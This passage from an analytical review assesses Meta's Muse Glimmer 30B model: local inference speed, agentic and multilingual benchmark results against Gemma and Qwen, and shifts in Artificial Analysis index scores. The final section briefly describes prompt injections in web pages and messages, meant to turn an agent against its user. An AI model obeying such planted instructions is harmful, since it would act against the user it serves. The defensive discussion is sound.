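These times do not include reading the prompt, which the drafter does not speed up. The M4 Max user measured a reading speed of 269 tokens per second on a 512-token prompt with Core AI. At that rate, reading an agent's first prompt of 20,000 tokens would take over a minute. After that, software that keeps the KV cache between steps has to read only the new text.

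Heat can also slow generation. In the same user's tests, Meta's build slowed from 23.5 to 17.4 tokens per second over a series of runs without pauses, even on a desktop Mac Studio, which has better cooling than a MacBook.

On its model card, Meta says that Muse Glimmer runs at "practical speeds on consumer hardware" and is fast enough for "real-time agent interaction". The conclusion of *Muse Glimmer 30B* claims practical speeds only for a single RTX 5090. This narrower claim is fair, since even a long answer takes less than a minute on that GPU.

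Meta has not published speeds for the 24 GB cards, the RTX 3090 and 4090. If they also reach about 70% of the maximum speed their memory bandwidth allows, they should generate around 40 tokens per second without the drafter. With it, they could still be practical for most agent work.

On the Macs, the broader claim holds only for short answers. A wait of 15 seconds is acceptable in a conversation, but nearly five minutes is not, and an agent may need several long answers to finish one task. A MacBook is fast enough for work that can run in the background, such as sorting a mailbox overnight. For interactive work on a Mac, low or medium reasoning strength is the better choice.

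## How it performs as an agent against comparable open models

In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta claims "state-of-the-art performance for its size class on agentic benchmarks" and compares the model with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. The claim holds up well against Gemma, but only for some kinds of work against Qwen3.6. Muse Glimmer is better with tool servers, web research and assistant tasks, while Qwen3.6 is better at operating a desktop, working in a terminal and producing office documents. Four days after Muse Glimmer came out, Alibaba released a new 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that beats it on almost every test they share.

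### The scores side by side

The table gives Muse Glimmer's scores at high reasoning strength and its rivals' scores in their thinking modes. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports all of them, but Meta did not run all of the tests itself.

| Test | Task | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | Answering questions with tool servers | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | Meta |
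| DeepSearchQA | Web research | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 | Meta |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | 23.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 | Artificial Analysis |
| WildClawBench | Long assistant tasks in OpenClaw | 47.6 | 37.6 | 43.2 | Meta |
| GAIA2 | Assistant tasks in simulated apps | 43.3 | 36.4 | 40.0 | Meta |
| SkillsBench | Specialized work with written guides | 44.3 | 32.4 | 46.6 | Meta |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 | Meta |
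| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Office deliverables | 953 | 811 | 1141 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 | Meta; Qwen team for Qwen |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing software, harder | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 | Meta |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 43.6 | 43.4 | 39.8 | Artificial Analysis |
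| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 | Each developer |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, text only | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 77.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 | Meta; Google DeepMind for Gemma |
| BEAM 128K | Memory over long conversations | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.0 | Reported by Meta |
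| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 | Reported by Meta |

Muse Glimmer scores highest on 11 of the 18 tests, Qwen on 5 and Gemma on 2. That count is a poor summary because some gaps are a handful of questions and others are dozens. Five of the agent tests matter most for judging Meta's claim.

### MCP Atlas

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. In MCP Atlas, the model gets a question and access to more than 20 MCP servers, including GitHub, Notion (note-taking) and Twelve Data (financial data). It must work out which services hold the information, call them correctly and combine the results into an answer.

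Each question comes with a list of facts that the answer should contain. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the final answer against this list, and a score above 0.75 counts as a pass. If all facts count equally, an answer with four of five facts passes and one with three of four fails.

Meta ran each of the 500 public tasks four times. In an average run, Muse Glimmer passed about 65 more tasks than Qwen, a lead of 13 points, and 107 more than Gemma. The standard error of the difference from Qwen is about 3 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is Muse Glimmer's clearest win, and it shows that the model can find information through many unfamiliar tools, which is a large part of an assistant's job. However, the grade does not reflect how many calls the model wasted.

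### WildClawBench

WildClawBench has 60 long tasks in six categories: productivity, code, social interaction, search, creative work and safety. The agent works in OpenClaw and has a browser, a command line, files, email and a calendar. Of the tests in the table, this one is closest to what Meta built the model for.

Each task is graded by fixed checks, by GPT-5.4, or by both. Scores range from 0 to 1 per task, with partial credit, and the final score is the average over all tasks and three runs. Muse Glimmer's 47.6 therefore measures average credit rather than the percentage of tasks completed, since an agent that did half of every task would score 50 without finishing any.

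One point equals 0.6 of a task, so Muse Glimmer leads Gemma by the equivalent of six tasks and Qwen by 2.6. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, each model's average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead over Qwen could easily be due to chance.

### OSWorld-Verified

In OSWorld-Verified, the model operates a complete Ubuntu Linux desktop. It gets screenshots and can click, type, scroll and press keys, but it can't use the command line as a shortcut. Many tasks involve more than one application.

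When the agent stops, a program inspects the state of the virtual machine and awards a score between 0 and 1. Meta used 361 tasks, leaving out 8 that need Google Drive, and averaged four attempts at each. Qwen's lead of 9.7 points is equivalent to about 35 tasks, or nearly three standard errors. Running Muse Glimmer at its highest reasoning strength closes less than half of the gap.

The cause is unclear. All three models did about equally well at finding elements in screenshots, but they had a zoom tool in that test. Qwen was much better than Muse Glimmer at drawing boxes around objects in Roboflow's tests, so it may click more accurately. It may also be better at planning desktop work.

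Gemma's score is harder to interpret because Meta had it write its actions in the format of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other two models used the format of Anthropic's Claude. Meta may have chosen the format to suit each model, but it does not report how much the format affected the scores.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Stanford University and the Laude Institute made Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works entirely through a command line. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Tests check the finished work, and the agent either passes or fails each task. Artificial Analysis ran all three models in the same harness, Terminus 2.

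The benchmark has 89 tasks, so one point is a little less than one task. Qwen solved about 54 tasks, Muse Glimmer 46 and Gemma 39. Qwen's lead of eight tasks over Muse Glimmer is only slightly more than one standard error, so this result alone would not establish that Qwen is better. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller than that standard error, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

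### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA is based on 220 tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals from 44 occupations. The agent has to produce one or more finished files, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis gives it a sandbox for running code, several other tools and up to 250 turns.

The grade comes from comparing two models' work on the same task and choosing the better one. Artificial Analysis turns these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of comparisons that model A wins against model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

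share = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the version Meta cites, a rating of 1,000 stands for the human baseline. Muse Glimmer's 953 gives these expected results:

| Opponent | Rating | Share won by Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1141 | 25% |
| Human baseline | 1000 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 811 | 69% |

Qwen leads Muse Glimmer by 188 Elo points on GDPval-AA, so a judge would prefer Qwen's work about three times out of four. Artificial Analysis uses GDPval-AA as its main measure of agent performance and considers this kind of work Muse Glimmer's weakness compared with other models its size.

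### Different strengths

The other agent tests mostly fit the same division. DeepSearchQA has 900 research questions, many with several correct answers, and the model can search, open pages and find text in them. The score, F1, combines the share of its answers that are right, P, with the share of right answers that it finds, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has four correct answers and a model gives five answers, three of them right, its precision is 0.60 (three of five) and its recall is 0.75 (three of four), for an F1 score of 0.67. Muse Glimmer leads Qwen by 3.5 points on this benchmark and by 3.3 points on GAIA2.

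Muse Glimmer's lead on τ³-Banking, measured by Artificial Analysis, is larger in relative terms. The agent has to answer a simulated customer by finding the right rules in a bank's guides, FAQs and compliance procedures. Muse Glimmer passed 23.5% of cases and Qwen passed 16.7%. On older customer-service tests from the same family, Muse Glimmer passed 78% of airline cases, 87% of retail cases and 94% of telecom cases, so the banking cases seem to be hard because the agent has to search through unstructured documents.

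The two models do about equally well at software engineering. Qwen solves 6 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, and Muse Glimmer solves 7 more of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. Qwen also solves 2 more of the 86 tasks in SkillsBench, where the agent gets folders of instructions and helper scripts for specialized work.

This division makes sense given how the models were made. Meta's synthetic sessions were full of emails, calendars and tool calls, and the Qwen team advertised its model mainly for programming. But nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for Qwen's lead in office work.

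Muse Glimmer and Qwen have similar reasoning scores. Muse Glimmer's lead on AIME is equivalent to less than one of the 30 questions, and it is slightly behind Qwen and Gemma on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which require more specialist knowledge. It does better with long inputs, leading Qwen by 2.1 points on BEAM and 6.7 on AA-LCR, although Qwen has twice the context length. Qubrid, which sells access to AI models, called AA-LCR the standout result and reported an 11.7-point lead over the next model, but that is the lead over Gemma, which came third.

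Meta's claim to lead its size class is therefore too broad. *Muse Glimmer 30B* goes further in its conclusion, claiming that the model "surpasses comparably-sized open models on agentic benchmarks", but Qwen wins four of the nine agent tests at the top of the table, two of them by wide margins. It would be fairer to say that Muse Glimmer was the best of the three at using tools to find information, probably the best as a personal assistant, and clearly better than Gemma at agent work in general.

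### Does it matter who ran the tests?

Meta ran both Muse Glimmer and Qwen on eight of the 18 tests, and Muse Glimmer did better than Qwen on six. On the six tests that Artificial Analysis ran, Muse Glimmer did better on two. One would expect this pattern if Meta's test conditions favoured its own model.

It is weak evidence of bias, though, because the two groups of tests measure different things. Two of Artificial Analysis's six tests measure knowledge, where a model trained for tool use has no obvious advantage. Meta also measured and published the model's large loss on OSWorld-Verified, and Artificial Analysis confirmed the model's strength in tool use with τ³-Banking.

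Meta's test setup probably also gave Muse Glimmer a subtler advantage. Meta chose the harness, prompts and search engine, and it knows which settings suit its model. It ran GAIA2 and WildClawBench in OpenClaw, which also appears in Muse Glimmer's training data. Meta took the good precaution of using one search engine for every model on DeepSearchQA, but a shared harness can still suit one model better than another. Running Qwen in the harness its developers prefer would show how large this effect is.

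Meta's main safeguard against chance is to repeat its tests, usually three or four times and ten times for AIME. This helps less than it might seem. If n is the number of tasks and k the number of runs, then

standard error = √((B + W/k) / n)

B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and W measures how much results vary by chance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the error from W, and they can't correct for a harness that favours one model. On MCP Atlas, if B and W are equal, running each task four times instead of once lowers the standard error from 1.9 to 1.5 points.

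The scores for Qwen on SWE-Bench Verified, Gemma on IFBench and both on AIME come from the models' own developers. Developers have an incentive to report their best result, so any bias in these scores probably favours the rivals. Qwen's narrow lead on SWE-Bench Verified could disappear if the same team tested Qwen and Muse Glimmer. For SWE-Bench Pro, Meta ran Qwen on the original set of tasks instead of using the Qwen team's score, which came from a revised set.

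The objection about GAIA2 is more serious, because Meta trained Muse Glimmer in artificial worlds of the same design. Meta's contamination screening does not remove the benefit of that training.

Muse Glimmer leads Qwen by 3.3 points on GAIA2, or about 26 of 800 tasks. That is only 1.3 standard errors, even before allowing for the similar training, so GAIA2 provides very little evidence that Muse Glimmer is better. MCP Atlas and τ³-Banking provide better evidence because they use different environments.

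### Artificial Analysis's verdict at launch

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Glimmer, so the company could publish results on release day. Muse Glimmer scored 35, compared with 38 for Qwen3.6-27B and 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, scored 36.

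This was a good result for a 30-billion-parameter model. Qubrid listed it fifth of 140 open models in its size class, whose median score was 9. Muse Spark 1.2, the newer version of Muse Glimmer's teacher, scored much higher, at 57.

Raschka also noticed that Muse Glimmer was mostly ahead of Qwen3.6 in Meta's tests but slightly behind it on the independent index. He expected a few days of use to show where it really ranked.

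Artificial Analysis also tested factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, and Meta's scorecard does not include the result. Muse Glimmer answered about as many questions correctly as its peers, but its hallucination rate was 82%, compared with 49% for Qwen. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Meta removed training sessions with invented facts, but that filter covered agent sessions, in which the model could look things up. An agent can avoid many of these errors if it uses a search tool before answering.

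Direct comparisons by users add little. In *Muse Glimmer 30B vs Qwen3.6 27B* (2026), EmpirioLabs, which sells access to both models, gave each model one attempt at each of five programming tasks on release day. Five attempts can reveal a broken model, but they are too few to rank two models whose SWE-Bench scores differ by about one point.

### Why 35 points became 6

Muse Glimmer scores 6 on the current version of the index. In late November, Artificial Analysis put the median for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters at 12 and described Muse Glimmer as below average.

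The model itself did not get worse. Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in three steps:

- **Version 4.2, 4 September:** Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly mastered. It added AA-Briefcase, made up of office projects with thousands of source files, and GDP.pdf, which has questions about long professional documents. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train for the tests.
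- **Version 4.3:** Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking, one of Muse Glimmer's best tests, with AutomationBench-AA, which has business workflows across several applications. It also moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the much harder 4.0.
- **Version 5, 27 October:** The company added two more tests and upgraded three. Most of the index now depends on private data.

The September revision also changed how two tests in Meta's table are scored. Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the AA-LCR answer key and stopped failing SciCode programs that are correct but slow. Meta's figures for both tests predate these changes.

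The drop is this large mostly because the tests are harder. Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August, fell from 52 points to 20. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model solves 79.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 5.6% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. For this reason, Raschka warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index.

The median has also risen from 9 in August, even though the tests have become harder, so the group of models used to calculate it must have changed. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models that Raschka could match with Artificial Analysis's pages had a total on version 5. If Artificial Analysis tested mainly newer models first, Muse Glimmer's below-average rank comes from a comparison with stronger models than in August.

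The new index also suits Muse Glimmer poorly. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories. Applying its weights to the published scores of Qwen3.8 27B shows where a good small model gets its points:

| Category | Maximum | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25 | 9.9 |
| Coding | 25 | 2.8 |
| Science | 25 | 0.5 |
| General | 25 | 6.8 |
| Total | 100 | 20.0 |

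The coding and science tests are so hard that small models score close to zero on them. Most of the differences between small models therefore come from office work and the general category, where about half of Qwen3.8's points are for not hallucinating. Muse Glimmer was weak at both in August. Its strength, calling tools to find information, now has little direct weight in the index.

A score of 6 is thus a fair sign that Muse Glimmer is a poor choice for difficult professional work, but it is much less informative about how well the model sorts a mailbox or answers questions from a set of connected services.

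### The new competition

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Muse Glimmer. Three days later, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing". Muse Glimmer had 35 points on that index at the time.

The two models have several text-based tests in common:

| Test | Muse Glimmer (high) | Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) |
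|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 79.8 |
| τ³-Banking | 23.5 | 48.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.0 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| SciCode | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| AA-LCR | 80.0 | 82.0 |

The last two rows are only roughly comparable because the grading changed. The first two matter most for an agent. Qwen3.8 solves 25 more of the 89 terminal tasks than Muse Glimmer and succeeds twice as often in the banking test. The banking test was one of the few independent results that had supported Meta's claim. Muse Glimmer's xhigh setting raises its scores on these two tests to only 54.3 and 26.0. Qwen3.8 also has a rating of 1427 on GDPval-AA, but that rating uses a newer scale with a different anchor, so it can't be compared with Muse Glimmer's 953.

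Muse Glimmer finishes sooner than Qwen3.8 at its highest setting. It wrote 39.5 million tokens for the whole index and took 4.8 minutes per task, while Qwen3.8 wrote 128 million and took 27.9 minutes. Those times come from cloud services, but a threefold difference in tokens would matter even more on a laptop. However, when Qwen3.8 ran without reasoning, it wrote 37.5 million tokens, slightly fewer than Muse Glimmer, and still scored 10 points to Muse Glimmer's 6. Muse Glimmer's shorter output is therefore not much of a reason to prefer it for the kinds of work in the index.

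Other companies have also released strong models of about this size. Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini in November, and Artificial Analysis gave it 20 points. The newest competitor is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use, coding and long tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports its index score along with those of several rivals:

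| Model | Parameters | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | similar to Qwen4-35B-A3B | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 6 |

Qwen4-35B-A3B has the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. In Alibaba's own results, it beat Qwen3.8 27B on 10 of 12 tests. It is a mixture-of-experts model that can run in 18 GB of memory, according to 智东西. It uses about a tenth as many weights per token as Muse Glimmer. Reading the weights limits speed on a Mac, so it should run several times as fast as Muse Glimmer there when neither model uses a drafter.

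Meta's experiment compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same training budget. Qwen4's mixture model also has a newer architecture and different training, so its success doesn't refute Meta's result. But users choose between finished models, and Qwen4's mixture scores higher than Muse Glimmer while using less computation per token.

The best closed models are even further ahead. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, has 28 points on the current index, and Google's much stronger Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October. As of December, Muse Glimmer is no longer among the leading open models of its size on general measures. The case for choosing it as an agent now depends on narrower advantages, mainly its small KV cache and its results on MCP Atlas and in OpenClaw. A direct comparison with the newer models would be most useful in these areas.

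## What support for more than 100 languages means

Meta says on the model card that it trained Muse Glimmer on data from more than 100 languages. The introduction to *Muse Glimmer 30B* puts the number of supported languages at about 140. The appendix gives an exact count of 137 language varieties, 88 with "strong" support and 49 with "usable" support.

The statement about training data commits Meta to the least, since a language could qualify with very little text. Meta does not disclose how much text it used in each language, though it gives the mix behind the tokenizer's vocabulary (35% multilingual text, 35% code, 15% mathematics and 15% English). That mix affects how many tokens a sentence takes up in each language, but it doesn't show how well the model learned any language. The figure of about 140 is presumably 137 rounded up, so 137 is the figure worth examining.

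### The rule behind the count

Meta had the model translate texts from three benchmarks into and out of English. WMT24++ pairs English with 55 languages and dialects, FLORES+ with 212 and BOUQuET with 274. The score, chrF++, measures how many short strings of characters and words a translation shares with a human reference. If P is the share of the translation's strings that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's strings that occur in the translation, the usual version is

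chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

With P at 50% and R at 60%, the score is 58. A good translation loses points wherever its wording differs from the reference, so the score is not the percentage of the translation that is correct.

A language variety has strong support if the model scores at least 50 in both translation directions, and usable support if it scores from 40 to 49. The model needs to reach these scores on only one benchmark, so a variety can qualify on the easiest text available for it. Even so, at most half of the varieties tested qualified, since BOUQuET alone covers 274.

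The rule does not test whether the model can answer a question, follow instructions or call a tool in each language. *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls translation quality "a poor predictor of agentic readiness". Meta gives no count for rival models. Gemma 4 31B translates slightly better on average, so it might well support more varieties by the same rule.

### Who is on the list and who is missing

Six languages appear twice. Catalan, French, Portuguese and Spanish each have two regional forms, Hindi has two scripts, and Levantine Arabic has a northern and a southern form. Counting each once brings the total to 131. Arabic has six entries in total. Meta says that the number refers to varieties.

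Chinese, Japanese and Korean are not on the list. Muse Glimmer scores above 56 when it translates from them into English, but only 33.9, 34.9 and 36.5 in the other direction. These low scores are at least partly due to the metric, chrF++, which penalizes scripts that don't put spaces between words or that write a whole syllable as one character. Both rivals also fall below the threshold for these languages. On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Muse Glimmer scores 81.5 in all three, about the same as in languages with strong support. Meta therefore doesn't treat their absence from the list as a lack of support, but it applied the rule for inclusion strictly.

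Elsewhere, the same appendix is less strict and puts all ten languages of its agent test, including Chinese and Japanese, in the strong tier.

Some of the other placements are also strange. Samoan and Liberian Kreyol have strong support. So do Croatian and Bosnian, both listed in Latin script, while Serbian, which is very close to both but listed in Cyrillic, is only usable. The list is a rough first indication of whether the model will work in a particular language.

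### An agent test in ten languages

The best evidence on multilingual agents comes from *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a translated version of GAIA2, the test of assistant tasks in simulated applications. They translated both the requests and the contents of the applications, such as emails and calendar entries. The benchmark has 640 tasks per language. The team works at Meta, and several members also contributed to Muse Glimmer.

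*Muse Glimmer 30B* reports these success rates, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Language | Muse Glimmer (medium) | Muse Glimmer (high) | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 73.7 | 56.6 | 43.2 |
| German | 63.2 | 65.9 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
| Spanish | 63.9 | 65.0 | 50.4 | 39.5 |
| Portuguese | 64.6 | 64.9 | 48.3 | 40.8 |
| French | 63.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Indonesian | 62.0 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 39.0 |
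| Italian | 60.7 | 61.8 | 46.6 | 39.7 |
| Turkish | 60.1 | 60.1 | 44.6 | 36.5 |
| Chinese | 56.5 | 56.4 | 43.7 | 34.1 |
| Hindi | 59.7 | 53.6 | 38.9 | 32.5 |
| Japanese | 53.0 | 50.0 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Average without English | 60.7 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 37.5 |

Muse Glimmer leads in every language tested. At high reasoning strength, its smallest lead over Qwen is 12.7 points, more than four standard errors. It scores higher in Japanese, its worst language, than Gemma does in English.

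Muse Glimmer's lead comes from its English score, though. The model loses an average of 13.3 points in other languages, compared with 11.6 for Qwen and 5.7 for Gemma. It keeps 82% of its English score, while Qwen keeps 80% and Gemma 87%. So the test provides no evidence that Muse Glimmer transfers its skills to other languages better than its rivals.

Part of the drop comes from errors in the test, which Gemma 4 31B translated. One English task asks for events whose titles begin with "Research". In Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, "titles" became job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the English task in all three runs but failed every run in those languages. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that for Claude, 55% of the gap between English and the other languages is the model's own failure, 35% comes from translation defects and 10% from wrong grading. If the same split holds for Muse Glimmer, its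 own failures account for about 7 of the 13 points it lost. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, who work for the translation company LILT, also warn in *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) that machine translation can easily leave an agent test with questions and answers that no longer match.

The model's own failures matter more to users. In the three models that Caciolai and colleagues examined most closely, most of the extra failures outside English involved taking the wrong number of actions, such as sending one message too many, or replying poorly. Mixed scripts also caused errors, and Claude sometimes searched for a name only in Chinese characters when the application had stored it in Latin letters. Nobody has published such an analysis for Muse Glimmer.

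### More thinking hurts in Hindi and Japanese

Raising the reasoning strength from medium to high lowers Muse Glimmer's score by 6.1 points in Hindi and 3.0 in Japanese. Meta attributes almost all of this to the search tasks, which is roughly right for Japanese but not for Hindi. Search is one of four equally weighted task groups, so its 11.9-point fall in Hindi explains only about half of the overall drop.

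One possible cause is that the model runs out of context. Caciolai and colleagues gave open-weight models 131,072 tokens, Muse Glimmer's full trained length, and found that this limit cut off up to 44% of runs in Hindi, 34% in Japanese and 20% in Chinese. They repeated those runs with a longer context where the model supported it. Longer thinking fills the context sooner, and Muse Glimmer's losses are also largest in Hindi, smaller in Japanese and almost nothing in Chinese. Meta doesn't report how many of its own runs were cut short, so this is only a guess. In Hindi and Japanese, medium strength is the better setting for agent work.

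### Why English scores 73.7 here and 43.3 elsewhere

In Meta's main comparison, Muse Glimmer scored 43.3 on ordinary GAIA2, which is in English. The English row above also uses GAIA2 tasks, yet the score is 30 points higher. The two set-ups compare as follows:

| | Ordinary GAIA2 | English row of the multilingual test |
|---|---|---|
| Task groups | Execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability, time | The same without time |
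| Tasks | 800 | 640 |
| Harness | OpenClaw | Not stated by Meta; OpenClaw in the original study |
| Judge | gpt-oss-120b | Not named by Meta; gpt-oss-120b with adapted prompts in the original study |
| Runs per task | 3 | 3 |

The missing group explains part of the gap. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a time task in which the agent messages some colleagues and must order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks, and even GPT-5 at high effort failed on such tasks.

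Suppose each model failed every time task. Its ordinary score would then come entirely from the other 640 tasks, which sets an upper limit on its average there:

| Model | Ordinary GAIA2 | Highest possible average without time | English score in the multilingual test | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 43.3 | 54.1 | 73.7 | at least 19.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 50.0 | 56.6 | at least 6.6 |
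| Gemma 4 31B | 36.4 | 45.5 | 43.2 | nothing |

The time tasks can account for Gemma's whole difference, but they leave about 20 points of Muse Glimmer's unexplained.

Grading is unlikely to be the cause if Meta used the judge from the original study. Caciolai and colleagues ran their judge and GAIA2's original judge on the same 462 English runs, and the verdicts differed in only three.

The harness is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Kimi K2.6 scored close to zero in OpenClaw because the harness dropped its reasoning and tool calls, so the team had to move it to another harness. A similar but milder fault could have lowered Muse Glimmer's score in the ordinary test. Another possible explanation is that Meta left out broken runs only in the multilingual test, as Caciolai and colleagues do with runs in which the agent barely started. This could account for the gap, but only if more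 than a quarter of the runs were broken.

The 73.7 also calls for caution because it would put a 30-billion-parameter local model ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, whose English results in the original study average about 71 and 52 over the four groups. The same study reports 47.6 for Gemma and 43.2 for Qwen, whereas Meta's results put Qwen 13 points ahead of Gemma. Differences in set-up clearly change these scores a lot. Muse Glimmer's training in very similar artificial worlds may have helped it, but that would raise its score on both versions of the test.

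In English, Muse Glimmer leads Qwen by 3.3 points on ordinary GAIA2 and by 17.1 points on the multilingual test. Both tests put the three models in the same order, so the ranking is more believable than the size of the lead. *Muse Glimmer 30B* highlights multilingual leads of up to 27 and 23 points in its conclusion. These depend entirely on the multilingual test, and the difference between its English results and those of ordinary GAIA2 is unexplained. Publishing the ordinary scores by task group and naming the harness used for the multilingual test would probably explain the difference.

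### Translation, reading and knowledge

Gemma leads on the tests that don't involve an agent, usually by a little:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24++, into English | 55.7 | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| WMT24++, out of English | 51.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| FLORES+, into English | 53.7 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| FLORES+, out of English | 41.4 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| BOUQuET, into English | 41.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 |
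| BOUQuET, out of English | 31.7 | 33.3 | 29.7 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension, 122 varieties) | 87.8 | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge and reasoning, 29 languages) | 80.1 | 82.5 | 80.5 |

All three models write other languages less well than they read them. The gap is large on FLORES+ and BOUQuET, which include many small languages. Muse Glimmer's gap on FLORES+ is 12 points, though part of that comes from chrF++'s bias against some scripts.

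On MMLU-ProX, much of Muse Glimmer's deficit comes from Wolof, a West African language that Meta admits the model does not cover well enough. Without Wolof, its average rises to 81.5, against 83.0 for Gemma and 81.1 for Qwen. The averages imply Wolof scores of roughly 41 for Muse Glimmer, 68 for Gemma and 64 for Qwen. In the other languages, Muse Glimmer stays closest to its English score, averaging 2.6 points below it, compared with 3.7 for Gemma and 5.2 for Qwen. It is therefore a safe choice for questions in a major language, but it can fail badly in a small one that its rivals handle much better.

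### Puzzles in unknown languages

Linguini uses 160 problems from the International Linguistic Olympiad, with 894 questions in total. Each problem gives a few examples from a language the model has almost certainly never seen, such as sentences with their translations, and the model has to work out the rules and apply them.

| | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problems solved | 8.8% (14) | 3.8% (6) | 2.5% (4) |
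| Single questions answered correctly | 17.9% | 18.8% | 14.4% |

Meta's scorecard shows only the first row, where Muse Glimmer solves more than twice as many problems as Gemma. Gemma is slightly ahead on single answers. Meta interprets this to mean that Muse Glimmer more often carries a deduction through to the last answer, which would be useful in an agent. But Muse Glimmer leads by only eight problems, a little under two standard errors, and it solves just seven at low or medium reasoning strength. Nearly all of the 75 languages are outside the supported list, so Linguini measures reasoning and provides very little evidence about language support.

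### Images and compressed builds

Meta's multilingual tests use only text, so they don't measure how well Muse Glimmer reads a scanned form in Hindi or finds a button in a Japanese program, although both are ordinary jobs for a local agent. Meta also publishes no scores by language for the compressed builds.

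## Privacy, hidden instructions and the risks of open release

Running Muse Glimmer locally keeps prompts, files and the model's reasoning away from a hosting company, which is partly why Hugging Face recommends it for personal assistants and document analysis. A hosted agent can't offer the same protection. Meta's cloud agent, Muse, keeps each user's data on a separate virtual computer, but Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that some data still leaves this computer for the model to process.

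The protection does not cover the agent's actions, because the agent decides what to put in the emails it sends. The agent also reads web pages and messages from strangers, which can contain prompt injections, or instructions meant to turn it against its user. Both dangers depend on how the model behaves, so Meta trained Muse Glimmer to handle them.

### Privacy depends on the context

Meta's privacy training follows contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether sharing a fact is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient's diagnosis belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. An assistant that withheld the diagnosis from everyone would also be making a mistake, because the doctor needs it to treat the patient.

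Suppose the physiotherapist from the earlier example can't make Thursday because she has a hospital scan, which the agent can see in her calendar. Tom needs to know the new meeting time, but not about the scan.

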